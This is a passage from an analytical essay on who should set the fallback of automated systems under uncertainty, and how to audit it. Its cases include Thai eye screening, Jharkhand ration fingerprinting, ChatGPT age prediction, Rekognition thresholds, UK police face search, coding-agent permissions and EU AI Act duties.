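Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness. Google built a system that looks for this damage in photographs of the back of the eye. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used the system at eleven clinics in Thailand. The nurses had previously sent their photographs to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness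 AI fell short in real-life tests*, a confirmed result could take up to ten weeks, whereas the new system could produce one in ten minutes.

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and designed it to reject photographs below a quality threshold, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review, reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told those patients to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hardest for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses sometimes lost time trying to retake or edit rejected photographs. Some nurses believed the rejected images showed no sign of disease and the appointments were unnecessary.

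It is defensible to refer patients when their images are unreadable, because a patient whose case is missed can lose their sight, while a needless trip takes a day. The patient who has to make the trip is also the one the referral protects. But "unreadable" here meant that the model couldn't read the image, and a person might have been able to read the same photograph.

Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes a later change to the protocol, under which eye specialists reviewed the ungradable images instead of clinics automatically referring every such patient. The quality threshold could stay the same, while much of the burden moved from patients to specialists. Suppose the system rejects photographs of 200 patients, 10% of whom need treatment. Automatic referral means 200 trips. If specialists can read three-quarters of the photographs, the 50 patients with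 unreadable images still have to travel, along with about 15 whose images show disease. At two minutes per patient, the review takes less than seven hours of specialist time and saves about 135 trips.

In a larger Thai study, specialists checked every image, including those the system could read. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports 2,412 referrals among 7,651 patients, or 31.5%. That total combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it does not show how many people travelled only because of a bad photograph.

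### Fingerprints and food rations in Jharkhand

India's public distribution system provides subsidised grain to about 800 million people, who collect it from local dealers using a household ration card. In 2016 and 2017, the state of Jharkhand began to require a fingerprint check against Aadhaar, the national identity number. This is identity matching, in which a reader compares a finger with the record stored under one person's number. The research described here concerns the fallback, meaning what happened to people when a match failed or no linked record existed. It did not test how well the software recognises fingerprints.

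In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the change with a randomised experiment and a later before-and-after comparison. The experiment covered 132 administrative areas, 87 of which introduced the fingerprint check before the other 45. They surveyed households in early 2017, before the second group started, to find out whether the check reduced leakage, meaning grain that the government supplies but cardholders never receive.

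The check alone did not reduce leakage, while more eligible people missed their rations and collecting them took more effort. In *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, a rejoinder to the study, Drèze explains that there was little to gain because, in the areas without the check, leakage was already down to about 20% and at most 3% of ration cards were fake. Much of the remaining leakage came from dealers who handed over less grain than they owed, which a fingerprint reader cannot prevent.

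Savings began in July 2017, when the state started using the electronic records to adjust dealers' supplies. If the records showed that a dealer still had undistributed grain, the state sent less the next month. It also applied this rule to stock that had built up before July, although many dealers no longer had that grain. In the areas that had started early, supplies fell by about 38% on average, and some dealers passed the shortage on to cardholders, who bore 49% of the reduction over four months. In the first month, an additional 1.6 million people in those areas, 13% of all beneficiaries, received nothing.

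Drèze uses the example of a widow with worn fingerprints to show how the incentives changed. Before July, a dealer could give her rice despite the failed match, because the government was paying for it. Afterwards, unrecorded rice was deducted from the dealer's next delivery, so the dealer, who had been an informal human fallback, now had to pay for helping her.

The state also cancelled ration cards with no linked Aadhaar number and described them as fake. The Wire, an Indian news site, reported the researchers' finding that close to 88% of the deleted cards belonged to genuine households. Unlinked cards tended to belong to poorer, less educated and lower-caste families, and nobody told them about the cancellation. Drèze writes that an 11-year-old girl from one such family died after prolonged hunger in September 2017. In these cases, officials had treated a missing record as evidence of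 fraud, without any fingerprint having failed to match.

The two sides disagree much more about the benefits than the harm. Muralidharan and colleagues conclude that corruption fell but 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point. Drèze objects that the fall did not come from the randomised part of the study and mostly recovered grain lost earlier. The objection has merit, because the effect had largely faded within three months and the state suspended the policy after four. The experiment gives good evidence that the fingerprint check caused losses without savings. The evidence that the later rule reduced corruption is weaker and covers a short period.

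### ChatGPT and users of uncertain age

OpenAI faces a similar choice when it cannot tell whether a ChatGPT user is an adult. *Building towards age prediction* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that the company would place users in the under-18 version if it was not confident about their age or had incomplete information. Adults could then prove their age to get the full version. On the same day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, explained in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* (2025) that the company ranks safety above privacy and freedom for teenagers. He acknowledged that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy but called it a "worthy tradeoff".

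Few companies state the value judgement behind a fallback so openly. In Altman's example, ChatGPT should help an adult write a story that depicts a suicide but should not discuss suicide with a teenager, even for creative writing. A novelist whose age the system cannot determine would therefore lose that help. Altman added that OpenAI would try to contact the parents of an under-18 user with suicidal thoughts and, if it could not reach them and harm was imminent, would contact the authorities. If the same response applies to accounts of uncertain age, a misclassified adult could lose privacy at a very difficult moment.

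OpenAI's age prediction system went into use in January 2026. *Our approach to age prediction* (OpenAI, 2026) lists its signals, including account age, the times of day when someone is active, and the user's stated age. None of these reliably separates adults from teenagers. For example, a night-shift worker and a sleepless 16-year-old may use ChatGPT at the same hours.

If treating a teenager as an adult is nine times as bad as restricting an adult, then under the usual formula the system should restrict every account with at least a 10% chance of belonging to a teenager. Of the accounts exactly at that threshold, nine in ten belong to adults. OpenAI has not stated a ratio or a threshold. It concedes on its help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, that the prediction is "not perfect", but neither that page nor the earlier statements give an error rate or a number of complaints. Even a 1%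 error rate among adults would restrict 10,000 adults in every million.

According to OpenAI's help page in mid-November 2026, an account that moves into the teen version stays active, and the user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age. Another company, Persona, handles verification and may ask for a live selfie, an identity document or, in Italy, both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate. Once a user has verified their age, OpenAI stops predicting it. The teen version limits graphic violence, sexual and romantic role play, and content that promotes unhealthy dieting, among other things. It also has no advertising, so OpenAI bears a small part of the burden of its caution through lost revenue.

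In January, OpenAI promised that wrongly restricted users would "always" have a fast, simple way to confirm their age, but by November its help page stated that verification was not available for every account. Adults could verify at any time if an updated age prediction had moved them out of the adult version. Other users had to check whether they had the option, and on phones a fault showed it to some people who could not use it.

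The September 2025 announcement, which gives the rule for uncertain cases, was still public in November 2026. The January statement says more softly that OpenAI will "default to a safer experience". The help page, where a restricted adult is most likely to look, mentions only predictions that a user may be under 18. An adult reading it could reasonably conclude that the system had found signs that they were under 18, when it may have had too little information to tell.

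### Who can contest the error?

The cases differ most in whether the people who bear the cost can do anything about it.

| Case | Who bears the cost | Whom the fallback protects | How they can contest it | What that costs them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan model that abstains | Applicants with sparse credit histories | Applicants and the lender | Difficult, because they may not know that the model abstained | A longer wait |
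| Thai eye clinics, original protocol | Patients with poor photographs | The same patients | A nurse can retake the photograph | Time, or a trip to another clinic |
| Jharkhand rations | Eligible households without a match or linked record | The public budget | Complain to dealers or officials | Effort, and missed food in the meantime |
| ChatGPT | Adults of uncertain age | Teenagers | Verify their age, where available | A selfie or identity document |

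Saltzer and Schroeder argue that people who are wrongly refused will complain, and so expose mistakes. Their argument fits ChatGPT best. OpenAI notifies adults it moves to the teen version, and many can correct the mistake in minutes. Each correction gives the company evidence about its errors, but the evidence is one-sided, because a teenager the system takes for an adult has little reason to report it.

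In Jharkhand, complaints from dealers and cardholders helped end the July policy, but only after people had gone without food for weeks or months, which a later correction could not undo. The Thai patients could do little individually about a quality threshold, and researchers who visited the clinics documented a problem that laboratory accuracy figures had not shown.

People in the worst-served groups that Jones and colleagues studied may not realise they have grounds to complain. If the classifier confidently but wrongly marks a patient's X-ray as clear, the patient receives an ordinary result, with no notice of a fallback and no second appointment, and may discover the error only when the illness gets worse.

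## Who should choose the fallback?

OpenAI decided how ChatGPT would treat users of uncertain age, and officials in Jharkhand decided what would happen after a failed fingerprint match. Someone else could have made either choice. The main candidates are the developer, the organisation that deploys the system, the individual user, the legislator or regulator, and the people whom errors affect. Four tests help to compare them: how well they know the system, how well they know the harm it can do, what their incentives are, and whether their choice would be legitimate, meaning that people who lose by it could still accept their right to make it.

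### Amazon's 80% default

Rekognition, a face recognition service that Amazon sells to other organisations, compares the face in a new photograph with a collection of stored faces. It returns the stored faces whose similarity score reaches a threshold. If none does, it returns no matches.

In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare the 535 members of the US Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs, leaving the threshold at Amazon's default of 80%. The ACLU's *Amazon's Face Recognition Falsely Matched 28 Members of Congress With Mugshots* reports that nearly 40% of the false matches were of people of colour, who made up 20% of Congress. They were therefore about two and a half times as likely as other members to be falsely matched. The test made more than 13 million comparisons, so an error rate of about one in 480,000 was enough to falsely match 28 members,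 or one in 19.

Amazon blamed the 80% setting. In a reply quoted by Gizmodo, it said 80% was acceptable for photographs of hot dogs, chairs and animals but not for identifying people, and that it guided police to use at least 95%. Amazon then recommended 99%. The timeline in ACLU (2018) dates that recommendation to the day after the first reply, while *About-Face*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, puts both statements on the same day. The instructions for searching arrest photographs that Amazon had published a year earlier, written with the sheriff's office of Washington County, Oregon, used 85%.

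Amazon had a fair point about the test, since a higher threshold would have removed at least some of the false matches. But in its reply, Amazon also conceded that the default was wrong for a use it was promoting to police. ACLU of Northern California objected that Amazon never asked customers what they wanted Rekognition for and gave them all the same default. Amazon knew how the scores behaved but not whether a customer was sorting holiday pictures or looking for a robber. No single threshold suits both uses, because a false match does almost no harm in a photo album but can put an innocent person in jail when police rely on it.

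After the dispute, the default stayed the same. AWS's *SearchFacesByImage*, the technical documentation from Amazon's cloud computing division, still listed it as 80% in August 2026 and allowed any value from 0 to 100. In a related service for streaming video, Amazon raises any threshold below 80 to 80, according to AWS's *FaceSearchSettings*. A developer can therefore set a minimum, although this one is far below the 99% that Amazon recommends for police. Amazon could also have supplied no default and required every customer to enter a number, which would at least have made someone think about it.

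### How often people change a default

The default matters partly because customers may never replace it. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes how Jared Spool, a software usability researcher, collected Microsoft Word settings files from several hundred people. The blog post *A Culture of User Neglect* (2012) quotes his finding that fewer than 5% had changed any of the 150 or more settings. Spool also asked people at Microsoft why automatic saving was off by default. A programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as a placeholder, expecting someone to supply the real values later, and nobody did.

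That was an informal survey of volunteers. Larger studies find that defaults have a strong effect on average, but that the effect varies widely. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises 58 studies with 73,675 participants, in which people given two options chose the preselected one 27% more on average. *The Limits of Defaults* (2021) points out that the effects in those studies ranged from negative to very large, and that some later policy trials found no benefit from a default.

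Most of this research concerns individuals making choices for themselves. A police force that buys software has technical staff and its own purpose, so it may be more willing than an individual to change a setting, though not necessarily to a more cautious one.

### Police forces that wanted more leads

In early 2019, the Washington County sheriff's office was the only police client Amazon had acknowledged. It told Gizmodo that it used no threshold. According to POGO, its system returned the five most similar faces, no matter how low their scores were. If each person appears once in the collection, at least four of those five must be wrong, and all five are wrong if the suspect has never been arrested there.

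The sheriff's office defended this by describing the results as leads, not matches. Investigators had to decide whether a face was the right one, and policy forbade them to act on a lead alone. The office also had evidence against a stricter threshold, since one of its slides showed a correct match that scored only 96.03%, which the search would have missed at Amazon's recommended 99%. An Amazon spokesman then praised the force for being "willing to trade a lower confidence level for more leads", although Amazon had just told critics that 99% was the proper setting. The company later returned to recommending 99%.

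A low threshold can be reasonable if careful checking follows. *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026) describes police in Florida who treated candidate matches as sufficient grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate. A low threshold is dangerous for a force without thorough investigators, and a developer can't easily tell whether the force it is selling to has them.

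British police have made the same trade-off, knowing more about whom the errors would affect. Forces use facial recognition software to search a national database of about 19 million custody photographs. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software suggested more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a match, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later after forces complained of too few leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

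The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the number of searches at around 25,000 a month. At that volume, the higher threshold would have left about 10,500 more searches a month without a candidate. The forces counted these as losses, but a lead is valuable only if it points to the right person. The police documents that Wilding and Boffey quote do not show how many of the lost candidates were the right person, and without that figure nobody can calculate whether the reversal was worthwhile. The Home Office reports that the operational setting finds the right face in more than 99% of searches when that face is in the database, but it gives no such figure for the higher setting.

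The forces know their own work and face the consequences when a crime goes unsolved, but a wrong match harms them much less than it harms the person officers question. The UK forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they questioned because of a wrong match. The Home Office and the police chiefs' council refused to disclose the current threshold, so the people it was most likely to harm could not challenge it. As public bodies, police forces have some claim to make such decisions, but secrecy weakens that claim considerably.

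Deployers sometimes choose well. London's Metropolitan Police also scans crowds with live cameras. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, reports that with a threshold of 0.6 on that system's scale, 2,067 of its 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct. The National Physical Laboratory recommends a threshold of 0.64. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that police can lower the threshold without asking a judge, so the public depends on each force continuing to choose well.

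A developer's strongest power over a deployer is to refuse the sale. Amazon stopped police from using its face-matching software in June 2020, during protests over the killing of George Floyd. Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021) reports that the company extended the ban until further notice. Amazon has told Computer Weekly that the ban applies only when police compare faces in criminal investigations. Refusing a sale protects people from errors in Amazon's software, but a police force can buy from another company, whose software may be worse.

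### A personal ethics setting

Some philosophers and lawyers would give the choice to the person using the machine. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagine a driverless car with a dial for unavoidable accidents. At one end the car puts other people's lives first, at the other it puts its passengers' lives first, and in the middle it gives all lives equal weight. The passenger sets the dial and takes responsibility for the setting. The idea is attractive because it lets passengers make a moral choice about their own lives instead of leaving it to a programmer.

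But the dial also sets the risk for people outside the car, who have no say in it. Gogoll and Müller (2017), in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, argue that personal settings would leave even the passengers worse off. An invented case shows how. A million people all travel by car and also walk. Each year there are 100 emergencies in which a car must endanger either its one passenger or three pedestrians. One person's yearly risk of death from these emergencies depends on their own setting and on everybody else's:

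| Own car's setting | If all other cars minimise deaths | If all other cars protect the passenger |
|---|---|---|
| Minimise deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 |
| Protect the passenger | Almost 0 | 3 in 10,000 |

Each person lowers their own risk by choosing to protect the passenger, whatever the others do. If everyone does this, everyone faces a risk of 3 in 10,000, whereas a shared rule to minimise deaths would cut it to 1 in 10,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Gogoll and Müller conclude that the state should impose one setting on all cars, because that is in each person's own interest.

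Their conclusion assumes that people will still buy the cars. *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports surveys in which most people approved of cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save more lives. But they preferred to ride in cars that would protect them, and were less willing to buy a driverless car if the law required such sacrifices. If driverless cars prevent many ordinary crashes, a rule that keeps people from buying them could cause more deaths than it prevents.

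The objection from harm to others applies to everyday fallbacks, not only to the very rare accidents that force a choice between lives. In the earlier road example, a car that can only brake or drive on should brake if the chance of a person is above about 1%. A passenger who hates sudden stops might rate needless braking as ten times worse than the example does. The car would then drive on towards an object with a 9% chance of being a person, putting a pedestrian at risk to give the passenger a smoother ride.

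The user has a much better claim to choose the fallback when the consequences affect mainly them. Someone searching a family archive, for example, can reasonably decide how uncertain a date must be before the software withholds it. They know best how they will use the date, and hardly anyone else suffers if it is wrong.

### Layered permissions in a coding agent

Many systems fall between these cases, and some divide the choice. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. As Anthropic documented it in early 2026, the program works with lists of commands that it may run, must ask about or must not run. A prohibition always overrides a permission. A command that matches none of the lists poses much the same problem as an unrecognised input, and three parties share the choice of what happens next:

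- Anthropic supplies the default, which is to ask the user before most actions that could change something.
- The user's employer can install rules that the user cannot override, including prohibitions on particular commands.
- The user can choose a mode that refuses everything not approved in advance, or one that skips the questions and permits nearly everything, unless the employer has disabled it.

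This arrangement lets each party make a decision it knows something about. The employer knows which database must never be deleted, and the user knows what today's task requires. The weakness is in asking the user for approval. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely, though most requests may simply have been harmless. The company also added a mode in which another model judges which actions are safe. Turning this on moves part of the decision back to the developer, whose classifier can also receive unfamiliar commands.

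The layers also include nobody outside the company. If the agent deletes a shared database, the company's customers may lose their records even though they had no part in choosing any of the settings.

### The civilian presumption in war

States have sometimes chosen a fallback by treaty. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions, protects civilians from deliberate attack. Under Article 50(1), soldiers who are unsure whether a person is a civilian must consider that person a civilian. The rule resembles a fail-closed fallback, where the action blocked is an attack.

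The treaty deals with incentives that a soldier or commander could hardly set aside. Someone who may soon come under fire has strong reasons to treat a person they can't identify as an enemy, and that person has no say in the decision. The states that negotiated the rule did so away from any particular battle, and each had civilians who might one day need the protection. That makes the rule more legitimate than a setting an army chose for itself.

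Yet the treaty sets the fallback without specifying how much doubt triggers it. If any chance that a person was a civilian were enough, almost no attack on a person could be lawful. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption applies only where substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information, and that the presumption does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. The United States never ratified the protocol. Its Defense Department long denied that customary law contained such a presumption, but changed its manual in 2023 to tell forces to presume that people are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

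An engineer who builds a targeting aid therefore can't get the threshold from the treaty. If the software estimates a 20% chance that a person is a civilian, one army might consider that substantial doubt and another might not. The law does rule out some designs, such as one that labels every unclassified person a combatant.

### Laws that require a fallback without naming it

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 leaves more open than Article 50(1) does. It sets duties for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, lending, public benefits and policing:

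- Article 9 requires the maker to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them, and judge whatever risk remains to be acceptable. The maker must test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has defined beforehand.
- Article 13 requires instructions that tell the deployer how accurate the system is and which foreseeable circumstances could make it dangerous.
- Article 14 requires that people be able to override the system and bring it to a halt in a safe state. For remote identification by face or similar features, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though EU or national law may waive this for police and border authorities.
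- Article 15 requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this.

None of these articles ranks one harm above another. The maker decides which thresholds are appropriate, which remaining risks are acceptable and what counts as a safe state, and in many cases also assesses its own compliance. The Act makes it harder to leave a fallback to chance, because the maker has to document the risks and how it dealt with them. Two makers of similar software could still document opposite choices and both comply.

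The Act as adopted would have applied these duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products a year later, but these dates have moved. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

The Act largely leaves cars to separate vehicle law, which can be far more specific. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays ready to take over. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally has to wait at least ten seconds and then stop, braking at no more than 4 m/s². Regulators thus chose numbers that give the driver time to respond and protect the traffic behind from a sudden stop. They left the manufacturer to decide how likely it must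 be that an unclear shape is a person before the car reacts.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a broader standard, requiring self-driving cars to be at least as safe overall as careful and competent human drivers but leaving the choice of each fallback to the company. This standard could accommodate changes in technology better than a fixed braking limit, but it has the same weakness as any average crash rate. In 2025, the government planned to put the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

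Legislators have the clearest right to rank harms, and some companies would welcome their doing so. Amazon's Matt Wood, quoted in AWS's *The Facts on Facial Recognition with Artificial Intelligence*, compared a threshold to an oven temperature and said it was reasonable for governments to specify what temperature police should use. But a score of 99 from one company's software may not mean the same as a 99 from another's, and an update can change what it means, so a law that fixed the score would soon be wrong for some systems. A legal limit on how often innocent people of any group may appear in the results would last longer, though somebody would have to measure how often this happens.

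Britain may be moving in that direction. In November 2026, the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* announced plans for a law on police face recognition and an independent body that could monitor compliance and enforce standards.

### Asking the public

The people who live with a fallback often know its harms best. A nurse in a Thai eye clinic could have told Google about patients who could not afford a second trip. But it is difficult to turn that knowledge into a decision about a particular system.

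Before announcing its plans, the Home Office drew on a survey of 3,920 adults, chosen to represent England and Wales, and held separate discussions with under-represented groups. The discussions matter because most people in a representative survey are unlikely to suffer from the error. Wilding and Boffey report that at some settings the database software produced false matches for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. Black women are about 2% of the population, so a survey of that size would include only about 80 of them, and their answers would hardly affect the average.

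AI companies have also asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers turned the statements with broad support into a "constitution", a list of principles used in training, and about half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own. Anthropic then trained a small model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and the two did about equally well on language and mathematics. The following year, Anthropic added a principle from the exercise, on respect for people with disabilities, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

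OpenAI published a similar exercise in August 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible replies to sensitive questions and explained their rankings. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and changed some passages where people disagreed with the document. It postponed or rejected other changes.

Both exercises had some effect, which is more than many consultations achieve. But the companies chose the questions, recruited the participants and decided which results to adopt, so the public only advised. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn of "participation washing", in which an organisation uses people's contributions to make a system look fair while keeping control of it. The principles were also very general. The choice of fallback depends on how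 many wrong answers people would accept to avoid one unnecessary refusal, and a vote for a chatbot to be honest and cautious does not show that.

### Dividing the decision

No candidate does well on all four tests:

| Candidate | Knowledge of the system | Knowledge of the harms | Incentives | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best | Weak for uses it did not foresee | Sales, reputation and legal liability | Weak |
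| Deployer | Moderate, and dependent on the developer | Good for its own work | Keeps the benefits while others bear many errors | Fair for public bodies that act openly |
| User | Usually weak | Good for the user, weak for others | Favours the user | Strong if only the user is at risk |
| Legislator or regulator | Weak and slow to update | Broad but second-hand | Votes and lobbying | Strongest |
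| Affected people | Usually weak | Best, from experience | Favour their own group | Strong, but hard to represent fully |

This pattern is a reason to split the decision. The law would set limits, the deployer would choose within them and publish its reasons, and affected people would be able to contest the result. The developer would supply what the others need, above all the error rates at each threshold and for each group.

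For police face searches, the law might cap the rate of false candidates for every group and forbid arrests based on a match alone. Each force would then choose its threshold and publish it, along with the number of useful and useless leads it expects. Anyone questioned because of a match would have a right to know that and to complain to a body that could change the threshold. These rules would have made the British reversal of 2024 much harder. The forces could still have argued that they were losing too many leads, but they would have had to publish the evidence and stay within the cap.

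A fallback doesn't need a formal process such as a hearing if its effects are small, reversible and limited to the user. A photo program, for example, can let its owner choose the fallback and the threshold that triggers it.

### Objections to dividing it

Shared decisions can leave nobody responsible. In the Rekognition dispute, Amazon pointed to the customer's settings, the sheriff's office pointed to its investigators, and Amazon also suggested that government should specify the threshold. With three official decision-makers, an injured person might get a similar response from each. The best protection is to record who is responsible for each number before the system goes into use, and to hold that party accountable even if others advised it. This would not have settled what Amazon owed to people harmed by a default it knew was unsuitable, so the law would also have to assign responsibility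 for defaults.

Deployers who must give reasons for their choice may write them without thinking the choice through. A large police force has analysts who can estimate the effect of a threshold, but a small clinic may copy a paragraph from the developer's brochure, which would in effect leave the choice to the developer. Regulators could help small deployers by publishing worked examples of settings for common uses, but every deployer that adopted those settings would repeat any mistake the regulator had made.

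Contesting a result comes too late for some harms. It could not undo the hunger in Jharkhand, and there is no time for it before a car hits a pedestrian. Where harm is fast or permanent, protection has to come almost entirely from limits set in advance, and the people at risk need a say when legislators write those limits.

Those limits may also reflect the majority's interests. Most voters will never be wrongly matched with an arrest photograph, and many want more crimes solved. An elected legislature could openly decide that 10,500 extra leads a month are worth the false matches. That choice would be legitimate in the ordinary sense, but the false matches would still fall mainly on Black women. Equality law and courts exist partly to restrain such majorities, but they can do so only if somebody has measured which people the system fails at the setting in use.

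## How can a fallback be audited?

Limits on fallbacks protect people only if somebody can check what a system actually does. A company might publish a threshold that its software no longer uses, or send uncertain cases to a reviewer who never opens them. An auditor, who may work for a regulator, a customer or the company itself, has to work out what the fallback does from the software, its logs and its responses to test inputs.

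### Following one letter through the system

Take the clinic whose software sorts referral letters, and suppose that letters it cannot place now go to a nurse instead of waiting twelve weeks. An auditor could start by following a letter from arrival to appointment and asking, at every step, what happens if that step fails. The classifier is only one of the places where this system can fail to recognise something:

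| Step | What can go wrong | What the software does | Result for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning | The page comes out blank | Files an empty document | No appointment |
| Reading the text | The handwriting is illegible | Passes on the few words it found | A category based on a fragment |
| Classifying | The letter fits no category | Sends it to the nurse | A wait for the nurse |
| Nurse's queue | Nobody opens the letter for five days | Books a routine appointment | Twelve weeks' wait |
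| Booking | No urgent appointment is free | Offers the next free date | A wait of unknown length |

The third column should come from the code and the logs, because the manual may describe only what the designers intended. In this example, the manual would probably mention the nurse but not the five-day rule, which returns patients to the twelve-week wait that the nurse was supposed to prevent.

Good logs make auditing much easier. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) proposes recording the input's identifier, the model version, the probabilities, the threshold in force and the final label for every decision. An auditor can then replay an old decision and work out which rule produced it, even if the company has since changed the threshold. Chandrasekaran designed the record for a model that answers "yes", "no" or "TBD", with "TBD"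 meaning that it defers. The record ends with the label, so at the clinic it would show that a letter went to the nurse but not whether the nurse read it.

### Test letters

The auditor can then send the system inputs that fit none of its categories, such as a letter in Polish, a letter meant for another department and a gas bill. Many of the test letters should describe urgent cases, since a wrong fallback does the most harm in those.

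The number of tests limits what the auditor can conclude. If 300 urgent letters in Polish all reach the nurse, the auditor can be 95% confident that the software misdirects fewer than about 1% of such letters. If only 30 letters all reach her, the limit is about 10%. As a rule of thumb, when no test fails, the limit is three divided by the number of tests. Neither result covers kinds of letter that the auditor did not think to test. Letters that have already caused complaints are a good source of tests because the auditor does not have to imagine them.

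Some developers automate part of the checking. *Verifiable abstention makes AI leak diagnosis accountable in urban water distribution networks* (2026) describes a system that accepts a leak diagnosis only if it meets a written list of conditions. A separate language model then audits the figures without seeing the first system's calculations or how confident it sounded. This auditor can reject a diagnosis, but it cannot approve one that failed a condition. The researchers tested it on evidence they had altered so that each figure passed its own rule, although the figures could not all be true together. This is a sensible test because the auditor's list does not include that error. But an auditor that can only add rejections cannot correct a system that abstains too often, which matters because an undiagnosed leak keeps losing water.

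### Counting by group and following cases to the end

Group averages can hide both who gets an abstention and what happens to them afterwards. Suppose the clinic received 5,000 letters last year, with these results:

| Language of letter | Letters | Sent to the nurse | Opened within two days | Opened later | Never opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4,500 | 90 (2%) | 81 | 7 | 2 |
| Other | 500 | 150 (30%) | 60 | 50 | 40 |

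The software abstained on 4.8% of all letters. Patients whose letters were not in English were 15 times as likely as the others to have their letter sent to the nurse. They were 180 times as likely to have a letter that nobody ever opened (8% against 0.04%), perhaps because the nurse put aside letters that needed a translator. An auditor who compared only the abstention rates would have missed most of the difference.

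The auditor needs to follow each deferred case until the patient has an appointment, gives up or becomes ill. This often requires combining the software's logs with another department's records. If the clinic cannot connect the two, the auditor should report that as a finding, because the clinic's managers cannot know how their fallback affects patients either.

### Working backwards from a threshold

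The auditor may also want to know which errors the system treats as more harmful. Designers can calculate a threshold from the weight they give to each kind of error. Inverse decision theory works backwards, inferring those weights from observed decisions. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) analyses how well this works and how many decisions it takes.

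In an invented case, an online service estimates the probability that each user is a minor, and it restricts the account if that probability is above 0.2. At exactly 0.2, the two actions must have the same expected cost, so for a threshold $t$ the usual formula gives

$$\frac{\text{cost of treating a minor as an adult}}{\text{cost of treating an adult as a minor}} = \frac{1-t}{t} = \frac{0.8}{0.2} = 4$$

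The service acts as if wrongly treating a minor as an adult were four times as bad as the reverse.

An auditor who does not know the threshold can estimate it from the decisions. If the highest score among unrestricted accounts is 0.17 and the lowest among restricted accounts is 0.22, the threshold lies between them and the ratio lies between about 3.5 and 4.9. Laidlaw and Russell proved how many decisions the auditor needs. To find the threshold to within $\epsilon$, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to observe

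$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

decisions, where $p_c$ measures how densely the cases are packed around the threshold. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, $p_c$ is 1, and about 370 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. If the scores near the threshold are only a tenth as dense, the auditor needs about 3,700.

An auditor who can choose the test cases should choose doubtful ones, because a service would treat obvious adults and obvious children the same way whether it ranked the first error as four times or forty times as bad as the second. Each well-chosen case halves the range in which the threshold can lie, so seven cases would locate it to within 0.01, provided the auditor can construct accounts with the required scores.

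### What the inference needs

The scores must be calibrated, at least near the threshold. If only 10% of the accounts with a score of 0.2 belong to minors, the service is acting as if the ratio were 9, and if a third of them do, it is acting as if the ratio were 2.

The auditor also has to know every action available to the system. Suppose the service restricts an account only when the probability that the user is a minor is above 0.6, and asks for an identity document when it is between 0.2 and 0.6. At 0.2, asking and leaving the account alone have the same expected harm, so asking is a fifth as bad as missing a minor. At 0.6, asking and restricting the account have the same expected harm, so asking is 0.4 times as bad as restricting an adult. Missing a minor is therefore twice as bad as restricting an adult. An auditor who overlooked the identity check and used only the 0.2 threshold would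 have concluded that it was four times as bad.

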